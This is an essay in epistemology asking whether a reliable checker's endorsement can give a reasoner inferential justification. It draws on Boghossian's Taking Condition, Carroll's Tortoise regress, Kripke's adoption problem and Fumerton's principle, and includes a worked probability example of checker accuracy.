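# Can endorsement by external verifiers transfer inferential justification to a reasoner?

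## The question and the terms it needs

People form many of their beliefs by inference. They draw a new belief from others they already hold, and if all goes well, the new belief inherits the justification of the old ones. They form many more by testimony, believing what someone tells them. Sometimes one person tells another that a piece of reasoning is sound. The hearer may then have a reason to believe the conclusion, or a reason to believe that the premises support it. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also make the inference itself on someone else's word.

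A student is working on a problem about a whole number n. She has shown that n² is even, so she believes it on good grounds. She now needs n to be even too, but she does not see why it should be. A checker looks at the page and tells her that it follows. The checker has gone over her work all year and has very rarely been wrong, and she has often managed to confirm the verdicts later for herself. The checker is a verifier (whoever or whatever judges a step of reasoning that someone else makes), and the remark is an endorsement, a verdict that the step is correct. At least four things can happen next.

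She may believe that n is even only because the checker endorsed that conclusion. Her belief that n² is even is then not part of her reason for believing it, and she would believe it just as firmly if she lost her notes on n².

Or she may take the checker's word for a slightly different claim, that if n² is even, then n is even. This is one form of the linking claim, the claim that these premises support this conclusion. Here she does infer the conclusion, without help, from the linking claim and the premise she already had. But the step the checker endorsed had one premise, and hers has two. This seemingly trivial difference is the basis of the regress Lewis Carroll presented in 1895.

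Or, encouraged by the remark, she looks for a proof herself. She supposes that n is odd, writes it as 2k + 1, and squares it to get 4k² + 4k + 1. This is one more than an even number, so it is odd. The square of an odd number is therefore always odd, so if n² is even, n must be even. She now sees why the step holds and no longer has to rely on the checker's word.

Suppose instead that no such moment comes, but the checker goes on marking her work for months, with a tick whenever she infers that a number is even because its square is even, and a cross when she does something else. (Process supervision of language models works similarly, with a verifier judging each step of a model's reasoning.) Eventually she makes the inference without hesitation but cannot say why it is right. She may later move just as smoothly from "n² is divisible by 4" to "n is divisible by 4", which is invalid because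 n could be 2. Had she seen why the original step works, she would have a way to catch this mistake without waiting for the checker to mark it wrong.

Ulf Hlobil's *We Cannot Infer by Accepting Testimony* sets three conditions for inferring on another's word: the hearer could not have made the inference without the testimony, she does not use what the speaker said as an extra premise, and the testimony does not merely help her understand the matter for herself. The student who adds the linking claim as a premise fails the second condition, and the one who works through the algebra fails the third. The student who just trusts the checker has not inferred anything from n². It is not clear what to say about the trained student, because ticks and crosses are not quite something one accepts, as one accepts a statement. Hlobil describes similar students, who can follow a recipe for writing proofs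 by mathematical induction without grasping what they are doing, and he denies that they are reasoning by induction yet. Others would say that the trained student infers perfectly well, and much of the disagreement is about her case.

### Inference, taking and commitment

In this debate, "inference" means the mental process by which a reasoner draws a conclusion from premises. Logicians also use the word for an argument, a set of propositions with one marked as the conclusion, and an argument can be valid even if nobody ever reasons by it.

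Inference requires more than a belief in the premises causing a belief in the conclusion. In *What is inference?* (2012), a paper to which much of the later literature replies, Paul Boghossian imagines a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. However direct the cause, he does not infer that there is suffering from the fact that he is having fun. The student could be in the same position. Suppose the word "even" has come up so often on her page that it sticks in her head, and she finds herself believing that n is even. Her belief about n² caused her belief about n, and the second belief follows from the first, but she did not infer it.

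This matters for justification, as an example in Blake-Turner's *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* (2020) illustrates. Hermione and Ron both believe that Harry, a gourmet, recommends burritos and that whatever he recommends is delicious. Hermione infers that burritos are delicious. Ron's two beliefs instead remind him of a new burrito place, whose successful advertising campaign leads him to believe the same thing. Hermione's inference can justify her belief, but Ron's transition adds no justification to his, though he may have other good reasons for it.

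Boghossian, following Frege, answers that Ron and the depressive do not regard what they start from as supporting what they end up with. He calls this missing attitude "taking" and requires it for all inference. Under his Taking Condition, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because she takes them to support it. (The paper reached print in 2014, and later authors usually cite the condition by that year.) These are separate requirements. A student would meet only the first if she took the evenness of n² to support the evenness of n, but believed that n is even purely because the checker endorsed it.

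Taking is an attitude of the reasoner, and it is easy to confuse with the linking claim, which is a proposition that is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. Some say this attitude is a belief, and others say it is an intuition, a state in which it *seems* to the reasoner that the premises support the conclusion. In the 2012 paper, Boghossian rejects both views and explains taking as following a rule.

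Boghossian's main reason for the condition is that reasoning is something a person does to find out what her other beliefs support, and he finds it hard to make sense of that if she has no view about support. He adds that the condition explains a difference between deductive and inductive reasoners. A scientist who learns that her inference is strong but not deductively valid need not mind, while a mathematician should mind very much, because the two took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The student is in the mathematician's position, which makes the checker's help slightly odd. The word of a checker who is very rarely wrong makes it probable that the step is valid, but the step itself is meant to guarantee, given its premises, that n is even.

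Not everyone accepts the Taking Condition, but a related fact is harder to deny. In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil observes that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer one thing from another while judging that inference to be bad. Someone who says "n² is even; therefore n is even; but that is a bad inference" sounds as though she has taken back what she just said. Her inference clashes with her judgment, although an inference does not obviously have a content that the judgment could clash with.

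One name for that something is commitment. Whoever draws a conclusion is answerable for the linking claim, or "on the hook" for it, as Blake-Turner puts it. Others can fault her if the premises do not support the conclusion, even when it is true. Someone who agrees that pancakes are delectable can still object to a person who concludes this from the fact that Hagrid likes them, since Hagrid may have bad taste. The student who holds her conclusion purely on trust does not seem answerable for the linking claim, though others can criticize her for relying on the checker. She could learn that the step was bad and, so long as the checker still vouched for the conclusion on other grounds, keep believing it without the awkwardness Hlobil describes.

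### Grounds, and holding a belief on them

The basis of a belief is the reason for which someone holds it. Smithies points out in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that a belief can have a basis without being inferred. For example, someone can believe that the sky is blue because it looks blue, without relying on a premise. Two people can also hold the same belief on different bases. The student who trusts the checker and the student who did the algebra believe the same thing about n, but if they learn that the checker had been guessing, only the first loses her basis.

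A person can also have good grounds for a belief without holding it on those grounds. Philosophers say that she then has propositional but not doxastic justification. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl 2022) adopts the standard account, on which doxastic justification requires both having propositional justification for the belief and basing the belief on whatever provides that justification. Suppose the student has heard the checker's verdict and has every reason to trust it, but believes that n is even only because she dislikes odd numbers. She has excellent grounds for her belief but does not base it on them, so it is not doxastically justified.

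An endorsement can clearly add to what the student has grounds to believe, but it is harder to settle how much she had grounds to believe beforehand. Her evidence that n² is even guarantees that n is even, but a case from Kearl counts against judging a person's justification by her evidence alone. Two birdwatchers hear the same song in the brush, and both recognise it as sounding like a predatory bird. Neil, a novice, infers that it is one. Ed, who has spent years learning to identify species by their songs, infers only that it is either a predatory bird or a mimic. Both are rational, so competence as well as evidence seems to determine which inferences a person would be justified in making. Some philosophers reply that competence is just more evidence, since Ed knows a conditional about songs and mimics that Neil does not. Kearl argues against that reply, which matters for the student because,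 if competence were only knowledge of the right conditional, a reliable checker could make her competent simply by telling her that conditional.

### Taking someone's word for it

The checker's remark counts as testimony in the broad philosophical sense. *The Epistemic Role of Testimony* applies the word to any genuine assertion that one person makes for another's consumption, which includes a stranger's directions and a tick in a margin as well as evidence in court. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the hearer needs reasons of her own to trust the speaker. David Hume thought that people rightly rely on reports only because they have found that reports agree with the facts. Thomas Reid thought that trust is innate and strongest in children, who have had no time to check anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* credits Coady, writing in 1973,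 with the modern names for the two positions, reductionism and anti-reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and has no unanswered reason to doubt it. Anti-reductionists drop the first condition and keep the second. Reductionists have to explain how three-year-olds can be justified in believing their parents, and anti-reductionists have to explain what is wrong with believing a notebook dropped by aliens that appears to be in English and describes tigers eating their friends.

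The student's case is designed to avoid this dispute. She has confirmed enough of the checker's verdicts herself to satisfy a reductionist, and an anti-reductionist doesn't require her to confirm any. Both would therefore allow her to believe what the checker says, but this leaves open what justification she gains by believing it.

### Two questions and five positions

Asking whether the student may infer on the checker's word raises two questions, whether such an inference would be justified and whether it is possible at all. Boghossian separates them with the case of someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic, with no proof in between. The inference would surely be unjustified, but Boghossian's point is that an ordinary person does not seem able to make it at all, because they cannot take the axioms to support the theorem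 without going through the proof. Hlobil's thesis about testimony also concerns possibility. He argues that no inferences are made by merely accepting testimony, and sets aside whether such inferences would be good ones.

The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. The student who trusts the checker has a justified belief that n is even, but she has not inferred it from the premise about n². If inferring on another's word is possible, a credulous student with a careless checker could also do it, without being justified. So a proof that endorsement leaves people with justified conclusions would not show that they had inferred them, and seeing someone draw an inference smoothly would not show that it was justified.

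There are five main positions on what the checker's endorsement can do. One starts from a principle of Richard Fumerton's, which *Inferential Seemings* ranks with the Taking Condition as the most prominent in the recent literature. The principle says that a belief inferred from evidence is justified only if the reasoner is also justified in believing that the evidence makes it probable. A reliable checker's word seems able to justify that further belief. Another position holds that testimony transmits justification, so a student who accepts what the checker says acquires the checker's justification.

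Hlobil holds that nobody can infer by merely accepting testimony, and that the student infers only once she sees for herself how the premise supports the conclusion. Blake-Turner holds that a reasoner commits herself to the linking claim in drawing the conclusion, so no earlier attitude, from the checker or elsewhere, has to move her to draw it. The last position is the least demanding. Smithies requires only the right kind of causal dependence between beliefs. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) require only that rules built into the reasoner's cognitive system guide the transition. On their view, the trained student could infer that n is even without explicitly thinking that her premise supports it.

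## Carroll's regress, and why accepting a rule is not inferring by it

When the student believes the checker's claim that n is even if n² is even, she has two premises, though the step on her page had only one. She already knows how to infer her conclusion from those two premises. But she could also ask the checker to endorse that inference, and add the new endorsement to her premises. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in *Mind*, Carroll imagines a reader who does this at every step and never reaches the conclusion.

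### The dialogue

Achilles and the Tortoise are discussing the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, and the Tortoise picks out three statements. A is the principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. B is the claim that two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to the same thing. Z is the conclusion that those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise suggests that a reader might accept A and B but not accept that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles thinks such a reader should give up Euclid and take up football. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as that reader and force him by logic to accept Z.

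Achilles writes the missing claim in his notebook as C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C, and Achilles expects him to accept Z. But the Tortoise says he could accept all three premises without seeing that Z must be true if they are. So Achilles gets him to accept D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. If the Tortoise still refuses Z, Achilles says, logic will tell him that he has no choice. "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down," the Tortoise replies, and Achilles writes it down as E. Some months later, by the Tortoise's count, they have written down a thousand and one steps and have several million to go.

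D fails for the same reason as C. Achilles wanted C to connect A and B to Z, but once the Tortoise accepts C, it becomes one more thing he believes alongside A and B, and he can ask what connects this longer list to Z. The same thing happens with any number of premises. If a reasoner has premises P₁ to Pₙ, the linking claim is that Z is true if all of them are. If she adds that claim as Pₙ₊₁, she has a different argument with a longer linking claim. The additions also don't make the argument stronger, because A and B already entailed Z, so the Tortoise had all the grounds he needed before he accepted C.

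In 1903, Bertrand Russell responded by distinguishing "if p, then q" from "p, therefore q". Someone can accept the "if" sentence while doubting both p and q, but anyone who says "therefore" asserts both. Achilles keeps collecting "if" sentences when he wants the Tortoise to say "therefore". Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll’s regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, offers an account of why the regress never ends. She holds that an argument presupposes, rather than states, that its conclusion follows. "Therefore" refers back to the premises given so far, so when Achilles turns the presupposition into a premise, "therefore" refers back to a longer list and introduces a new presupposition.

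### What the regress shows about taking

The Taking Condition faces the same regress as the argument Carroll's characters discuss. Suppose that the student's taking is a belief in the linking claim, and that this belief serves as a premise in her inference. She then infers that n is even from "n² is even" and "if n² is even, n is even". This is also an inference, so she must take these two premises together to support the conclusion. If that taking is a premise too, she has three premises and needs another taking. She would have to complete infinitely many inferences before she could complete one.

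In *Kripke, Quine, the “Adoption Problem” and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) make a similar point about rules. If every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule means inferring from it what one may do, then nobody can infer anything without first making another inference. They conclude that at least one of these assumptions is false.

So it cannot be true both that every inference needs a taking and that every taking works as a premise. There could still be takings, since a taking might do some other job. In his 2012 paper, Boghossian answers that the reasoner follows a rule, while Blake-Turner answers that she commits herself to the link in drawing the conclusion. Others hold that any taking would be a premise, and deny that inference needs takings.

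The regress is also consistent with learning a step by being told. A reader who accepts C purely on Achilles's word can legitimately infer Z from A, B and C by *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". The Tortoise never reaches Z because he treats modus ponens as he treated the original step, as something to write down and accept. However many steps a verifier endorses, the reader must at some point draw a conclusion herself from what she has accepted.

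Carroll may not have meant any of this. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the introduction to a collection of essays on the dialogue, report that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime and that more than 120 years of writing about it have produced no accepted resolution. Many scholars doubt that he had a specific purpose, but Abeles and Moktefi connect the dialogue with his long interest in "if" sentences and his dispute of 1892–94 with the Oxford logician John Cook Wilson. Pascal Engel, one of their contributors, identifies four problems that the literature on the dialogue discusses: what logical inference is, how people understand logical rules, what justifies those rules, and how norms guide reasoning.

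The regress above threatens the Tortoise's ability to draw Z at all. A second regress concerns what *justifies* him in drawing Z. If the answer is always a further belief that needs justifying in turn, this regress arises even for a reader who draws Z without hesitating.

The Tortoise also demands that logic *force* him to accept Z. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, report Corine Besson's objection to reading the regress this way. A rule that could move the Tortoise to Z would have to require people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs by modus ponens, and there is no such requirement, because it is sometimes more rational to give up a premise. Logic plausibly *permits* them to believe what follows, but a permission doesn't lead to a regress, because once the Tortoise knows that he may conclude Z, he needs no further permission.

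### Harry and the ravens

In 1974 Saul Kripke described someone who has the Tortoise's difficulty but is trying to cooperate, so the difficulty need not come from obstinacy. He was arguing against W. V. O. Quine, who had used Carroll's regress in 1936 against the view that logic rests on conventions. Quine said that conventions are general, so people would already need logic to derive anything from them. Yet in 1951 Quine proposed that people can revise the laws of logic much as they revise any other scientific hypothesis. Kripke thought this proposal failed for the same reason, because someone who accepts a logical law as a hypothesis still has to draw consequences from it.

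Kripke imagines a man who doesn't see that a universal statement implies its instances, but who accepts Kripke's authority on the matter. The man believes that all ravens are black because Kripke told him so, but he can't infer that a raven locked in a dark room, where he can't see it, is black. Kripke tells him that a universal statement implies every one of its instances, and he believes it. He also agrees that "All ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "This raven is black" is an instance of it. When Kripke puts these points together for him, he still says he isn't sure that he has to accept the conclusion. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, calls the man Harry and his predicament the adoption problem.

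The rule Harry lacks is *universal instantiation*, which leads from a statement about all things of some kind to a statement about one of them. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, spells out the reasoning Harry would need in order to apply what Kripke told him. In outline it goes like this:

1. Anyone who accepts a universal statement should accept all its instances. (Harry has Kripke's word for this.)
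2. So if Harry accepts "All ravens are black", which is universal, he should accept all its instances. (From 1, by universal instantiation.)
3. He does accept it, and it is universal.
4. So he should accept all its instances. (From 2 and 3, by modus ponens.)
5. So if "This raven is black" is one of them, he should accept it. (From 4, by universal instantiation.)
6. It is one of them.
7. So he should accept "This raven is black". (From 5 and 6, by modus ponens.)

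Fiore assumes that Harry is good at modus ponens, so Harry could get to line 4 or line 7 if he had the lines before it. But he cannot get from line 1 to line 2, or from line 4 to line 5, because both steps go from a claim about all statements of some kind to a claim about one of them. He could not make that kind of step with ravens either. He knows which statements are universal and which are their instances, so his grammar does not explain the failure.

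Kripke could help Harry by telling him that if all ravens are black, then this one is. Harry would then conclude by modus ponens that this raven is black. But he would need Kripke's help again for each new raven. Like the student who accepts a linking claim as an extra premise, he would have one more justified conclusion but would be no better at drawing such conclusions himself.

Padró presents the problem as a dilemma. If Harry already infers by universal instantiation, he doesn't need to adopt it, and if he doesn't, he can't. To "adopt" a rule here is to begin inferring by it for the first time because one has accepted a statement of it. If Kripke's words merely jolted Harry's brain, as a pill or a blow to the head might, he could start inferring by the rule without having adopted it. Padró gives a parallel argument for modus ponens, since the statement of that rule is itself an "if" sentence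 and Harry would need modus ponens to apply it.

Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) trace the adoption problem to a few assumptions in their survey of the debate, *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*. One is that adopting a rule means starting to infer by it *because* one has accepted it. Another is that accepting a rule can have this effect only if the reasoner uses the rule as a premise to work out what it implies about the case in front of her. A third is that she can work this out only if she can already use certain rules, such as universal instantiation. If these assumptions are all true, nobody can adopt those rules, so anyone who thinks people can adopt whatever logic they like has to reject at least one of the assumptions.

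Boghossian and Wright question whether an accepted rule has to serve as a premise. A tennis player who decides to come to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second can follow that policy without stopping mid-point to infer what it requires. Perhaps an accepted rule could guide inference just as directly. A reasoner could then be guided by a linking claim without adding it to her premises, which would help with Carroll's regress. But the tennis player already knows how to run to the net and how to stay back, and his policy only settles when he does each. Harry does not yet have the ability that his acceptance of the rule is supposed to direct. Fairbank and Hlobil also note that it has proved hard to say what else an accepted rule could contribute if the reasoner does not reason from it.

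Boghossian and Wright also ask why Harry must have the ability before he hears the rule. Hearing it might teach him to instantiate both statements about ravens and the rule itself at the same time. Harry's seven lines do not exclude this. But he would not have worked out from the rule how to apply it, and it is hard to say how his case would differ from the lucky jolt.

### A rule that someone can adopt

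Most rules are not like universal instantiation. Fiore describes a pupil, Carrie, who has both universal instantiation and modus ponens. Her teacher gives her a rule she has never used: for any statements x and y, if you accept x, accept "if y, then x". The rule is valid in classical logic, where an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its second half is true, but it strikes many people as odd. Carrie accepts it on the teacher's authority and reasons as follows:

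1. For any x and y, whoever accepts x should accept "if y, then x". (The teacher's rule.)
2. So if Carrie accepts "My name is Carrie", she should accept "If 0 = 1, then my name is Carrie". (From 1, by universal instantiation.)
3. She does accept "My name is Carrie".
4. So she should accept "If 0 = 1, then my name is Carrie". (From 2 and 3, by modus ponens.)

She doesn't need the new rule to get from any of these lines to the next, so she doesn't get stuck as Harry does. By Padró's definition, she has adopted the rule. She doesn't have to see why it is valid, and Fiore allows that it may still seem *invalid* to her. The student could adopt a rule from the checker in the same way. If the checker tells her that any whole number with an even square is even, she can apply this to a new number m whose square she knows to be even, even if she has no idea how the rule is proved.

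A referee objected that Carrie's change is not rational, because she doesn't understand why the rule is valid. Fiore replies that people can rationally draw trivial consequences from Gödel's incompleteness theorem without fully understanding its proof. This is a good defence of Carrie's conclusion, which is justified if her teacher is trustworthy. But anyone who reasons from Gödel's theorem on trust uses the theorem as a premise, and Carrie likewise uses the teacher's rule as a premise. She infers her conclusion from the rule and the fact that her name is Carrie, whereas the rule describes a step from that fact alone. This counts as adoption on Padró's definition because Padró assumes, for the sake of argument, that following a rule means reasoning with it as a premise. Hlobil's conditions for inferring on another's word rule out such extra premises, so Carrie can adopt a rule on authority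 without being a counterexample to his view.

Cohnitz and Nicolai think adoption is possible in many more cases than this. They imagine someone who cannot yet infer that something is white from the fact that this piece of paper is white. Once he is told that if a given thing has a property, then something has it, he can apply the rule to the paper straight away. They argue that he needs only modus ponens and an ability to substitute particular expressions into a general pattern, which is much less than universal instantiation. Anyone who speaks a language already has that ability. A person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" also understands "Martin kisses Sam", because she can take the sentence apart and put other words in the gaps. Cohnitz and Nicolai concede that someone who started with no logic could not adopt modus ponens, but they point out that actual reformers of logic mostly want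 people to *drop* or restrict a rule, and dropping a rule does not require adopting one.

Fiore uses another character, Barry, to test whether Harry could adopt universal instantiation after all, given that he can speak. Barry draws instances from universal statements when they are about statements, but suspends judgment when they are about anything else, such as ravens. Once Barry is told the rule, he can go through all seven of Harry's lines, because the steps Harry could not take start from claims about statements. Barry can then draw conclusions about ravens. But he was already making some inferences by universal instantiation, so he has not adopted it in Padró's sense. Fiore calls what Barry does *weak adoption*.

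The speakers Cohnitz and Nicolai have in mind look a lot like Barry. It is debatable whether substituting words into a pattern counts as logical inference, but it is at least a limited ability to go from the general to the particular, and being told a rule can extend that ability to new subjects. Harry, as Kripke describes him, has no such ability to extend. It may well be that nobody who can hold a conversation is like Harry. If so, the adoption problem is no obstacle to revising logic in practice. But a speaker still relies on some ability to instantiate whenever she applies a rule she has been told, and she did not get that ability by being told a rule.

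### Training with a coach

In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) think that both sides expect too much of a stated rule. Inferring is a skill, and people don't acquire skills just by believing things about them. A high jumper who reads a description of the Fosbury Flop (going over the bar backwards) still has to practise it. Likewise, Harry should treat the rule Kripke told him as a description of a skill he wants, and practise inferring by it.

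But he cannot train himself. If he instructs himself only to infer an instance from any universal statement he believes, he will draw many useless conclusions and often miss the one he needs. The instruction has to specify when to infer: "If you want to know about some x, and you believe that x is an F and that all Fs are G, infer that x is G." But this instruction is general and conditional, so applying it takes something very like universal instantiation and modus ponens. Devitt and Roberts accept that the adoption problem is real to this extent.

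Devitt and Roberts propose that Harry hire a coach, who can apply the rule for him. Harry believes that all the animals in a certain film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and he wants to know about Alex. The coach says, "Infer that Alex talks," and he does. After enough examples like this, he starts making such inferences unprompted. Padró explicitly excludes training from adoption, but Devitt and Roberts reply that by this standard nobody could learn *any* skill, including typing and chess, on the basis of knowing about it. They grant that the drilling is largely not a rational process, but they think Harry is rational in deciding to learn the skill that the rule describes and in using that description to carry out his decision. They see no reason to require more of him than of someone learning to high-jump.

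Harry could plausibly learn to infer like this, but his acceptance of the rule seems to do very little beyond giving him a reason to hire the coach. If he had hired the coach on a friend's recommendation, without ever hearing the rule, the same drills would have given him the same skill. This would not trouble Devitt and Roberts, who doubt that the content of the rule guides anyone's inferences. They also say, in a footnote, that Harry must already know the difference between inferring one thing from another and merely associating the two, or he would not understand what the coach is asking him to do. So the coach is teaching a new kind of inference to someone who already makes other kinds.

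The student whose checker marks her work with ticks and crosses gets similar training, except that nobody tells her the rule or when to use it. If Harry counts as inferring after his drills, perhaps she does too. But the Taking Condition requires a reasoner to regard the premises as supporting the conclusion, and successful training does not show that either of them now does.

### Whether Harry understands "all"

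Harry may seem impossible for a simpler reason. On one view of meaning, part of understanding the word "all" is being disposed to infer "this raven is black" from "all ravens are black". If that is right, Harry doesn't understand what Kripke told him, so he never accepted the rule, and we can't learn from his failure what acceptance can do. Fairbank and Hlobil warn that this reply is risky for anyone who wants to defend the adoption of new logics. If people who reason differently with "all" or "if" mean different things by those words, it is hard to see how they could genuinely disagree about logic.

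Devitt and Roberts doubt this view of meaning, but they point out that even if it is true, Harry could still partly understand the word. He might be able to conclude that all the ravens are black after finding that each one is, and be unable only to infer from "all the ravens are black" that a particular raven is black. Boghossian and Wright call such an understanding "instantiation-neutral" and use it to construct their own adoption problem, which arises even if an accepted rule can guide someone without being a premise.

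To tell Harry the rule of universal instantiation, Kripke has to use "all" or an equivalent, and Harry can only understand that word in his own instantiation-neutral way. He therefore accepts something weaker than Kripke meant, and it gives him no guidance towards the new inferences. The same difficulty arises for "if" and for any other logical word that must be used to state its own rules.

Suppose instead that instantiation was part of Harry's understanding of "all" from the beginning and he had never noticed. Then he can come to accept the rule and use it, but he is not adopting anything new. Boghossian and Wright compare him to someone who knows what "downstream of" means and realizes for the first time that if one town is downstream of a second, and the second is downstream of a third, then the first is downstream of the third. Another person's remark might prompt him to think about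 it. Once he has, he can see from what he already understood that it is true, and it no longer matters whether that person is reliable.

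## The view that endorsement justifies the link between premises and conclusion

The student who still cannot see why n must be even has only the checker's endorsement to rely on. On the most favourable account, that endorsement gives her a justified belief that her premise supports her conclusion, which every justified inference needs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains the need with two cases. A man says that Fred will die soon because Fred has a serious cancer, but he admits that the cancer is only a hunch. His belief is unjustified because he has no grounds for his premise. Suppose he says instead that Fred's "lifeline", a crease across the palm, is short. He may be quite right about the crease, but he has no reason to think that creases have anything to do with length of life. One principle covers both failures. A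 person is justified in believing P on the basis of E only if:

1. she is justified in believing E, and
2. she is justified in believing that E makes P probable.

This is Fumerton's principle of inferential justification. Philosophers call the view that includes the second clause *inferential internalism*. *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise* (Fumerton 2015) proposes the principle for "idealized" inferential justification. Fumerton counts entailment as the upper limit of making probable, so the principle also applies to deductive steps like the student's.

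Leite, in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, defends the second clause at length. He imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and collapsed tunnels. When asked whether those are good reasons to think a lawn has moles, the man says he has no views on that. It is then hard to see how the holes could be *his* reason. Leite also cites Judith Thomson, who argued in 1965 that a person who says "p, so q" without believing that p is a reason for q is at best guessing. Leite grants that some guesses are reliable, but thinks that even a reliable guess looks like luck from the guesser's point of view, so it is an irresponsible way to form a belief.

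He compares this with a case of action. A woman in a noisy restaurant tells her companion to finish her chocolate terrine. Her companion doesn't hear her, but eats it anyway. He has permission, but he is still open to criticism because he has no reason to think he has it. If he had heard her, her word would have been enough to justify eating it. The student was in a similar position before the checker spoke, since the step was valid but she had no reason to believe it.

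### How a verifier could supply the link

Nothing in the second clause specifies where the justification must come from. In *The Epistemic Role of Testimony*, Fumerton holds that people who rely on testimony reason from a premise about what someone said, usually without spelling the reasoning out. Applied to the student, it would go like this:

1. The checker said, in these circumstances, that the step is valid.
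2. What the checker says in circumstances like these is usually true.
3. So the step is (probably) valid.

She has good grounds for both premises, so she is justified in believing the linking claim. She was already justified in believing that n² is even, so she now satisfies both of Fumerton's clauses.

This depends on the second clause requiring no more than a justified belief. Fumerton writes that someone who "fails to 'see' the connection" between a premise and what it entails lacks inferential knowledge. Although "see" suggests insight, he explains the phrase as not realising that the entailment holds, and people can come to realise things by being told. Taylor and Coppenger (2024), in *Inferential Internalism Defended*, describe the view as requiring that a reasoner be *aware* of the support relation. If awareness is more than justified belief, the student may not have it, because she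 has only been told that the connection holds.

The same idea can be extended from justification to inference itself. Some philosophers think that taking is a belief, namely belief in the linking claim, and this is known as the *doxastic construal* of the Taking Condition ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). People acquire beliefs by testimony all the time. If a taking is just one more belief, the checker should be able to give the student one, and she could then draw her conclusion because of it. (Hlobil agrees that this would follow, but he thinks that nobody can infer on another's word, and so he rejects the doxastic construal.)

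### What a verdict is worth

Some invented numbers show how much justification a verdict can give. Suppose that 60% of the steps the student brings to the checker are valid. The checker passes 95% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 steps, 600 are valid and 570 of these pass, while 400 are invalid and 40 of these pass. So 610 steps pass, and 570 of them are valid:

0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04) ≈ 0.934

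A pass therefore raises the chance that a step is valid from 0.6 to about 0.93. If the student is certain that n² is even, her confidence that n is even should be at least about 0.93, since the conclusion could be true even if the step were invalid.

Her position looks worse with a long proof. If ten steps have all passed and their chances of being valid are independent, the chance that all ten are valid is 0.934 to the tenth power, or about 0.51. Without the checker, it would be 0.006. So she can be justified in believing each linking claim on its own without being justified in believing that the whole proof is valid. Fumerton's first clause helps to explain this, because her premise at the tenth step is the result of nine earlier steps, and the chance that all nine are valid is only about 0.54.

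A second checker would help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, a step that passed both would have about a 0.993 chance of being valid, and ten such steps would have about a 0.93 chance of all being valid. A second checker that tended to miss the same mistakes as the first would help less.

These figures support confidence in the linking claims, and through them in the conclusion, but they don't show whether the student has inferred the conclusion from her original premise. Suppose a classmate works through the algebra herself and is right 93% of the time when a piece of algebra convinces her. The two students should be equally confident that the step is valid. The classmate has inferred that n is even from the fact that n² is even. The student may have done the same, or she may have combined the fact about n² with what the checker told her.

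### Children, golfers and astrologers

Fumerton's principle seems to demand too much. Small children draw conclusions without any opinion about what supports what, and most adults rarely think about it either. Leite accepts that very young children and most animals cannot satisfy inferential internalism, but he answers that mature people can be responsible for their beliefs in a way that a two-year-old cannot, so there may be a kind of justification that only mature people can have. This is reasonable, but if a child's inferred beliefs can be justified in some less demanding way, presumably an adult's can too, and that kind of justification may not require endorsement.

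For adults, Fumerton appeals to beliefs that work in the background. Someone on a golf course who hears a shout of "Fore!" should duck before working out why to trust it, but beliefs about golfers and shouting may still affect what he does. Fumerton thinks that people can have background beliefs about inferential connections too, and that these may concern particular inferences rather than general rules. The checker's endorsement fits this account well because it concerns one particular step. The student doesn't have to apply a general law to her case, the step Kripke's Harry couldn't take.

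But background beliefs also weaken the examples that made Fumerton's second clause attractive. He admits that no astrologer thinks Susan's birthday and the position of Jupiter are enough by themselves to show that she is about to meet the love of her life. Astrologers also rely on an unstated premise, that planets and human affairs are correlated, which they have no justification for believing. So the astrologer fails the *first* clause, and the man who read Fred's palm may too.

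Huemer (2002), in *Fumerton’s Principle of Inferential Justification*, concludes that the examples need only a weaker principle. An inference from E can justify a belief in P only if E actually makes P probable, but the person who draws it need not be justified in thinking so. He adds that Fumerton's stronger requirement leads to scepticism about all inferential justification. Fumerton, who credits Huemer's influence on this point, relies instead on deductive arguments. If E entails C, no premise is missing, yet a person who infers C without realising that E entails it does not seem to have a justified belief in C based on E.

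This is a better example than the astrologer, and it also matches the student's situation. The evenness of n² entails the evenness of n, so her step satisfies Huemer's condition before the checker endorses it. If that condition were all she needed beyond a justified premise, the endorsement would add nothing to the justification of her inference. But Huemer states it only as a necessary condition, so he could agree that she needs something more. That could be a justified belief about the link or the kind of competence that distinguished Kearl's two birdwatchers.

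### Where the justification for links comes from

The second clause also threatens a regress of justification. Because the student believes the linking claim on the basis of the checker's verdict, Fumerton's principle requires her to be justified in believing that the verdict makes the claim probable. A second verifier could vouch for the first, but she would then need to be justified in believing that the second verifier's word makes the first one's reliability probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if every such belief had to be inferred from another, people would need to complete infinitely many infinitely long chains of reasoning to be justified in believing anything.

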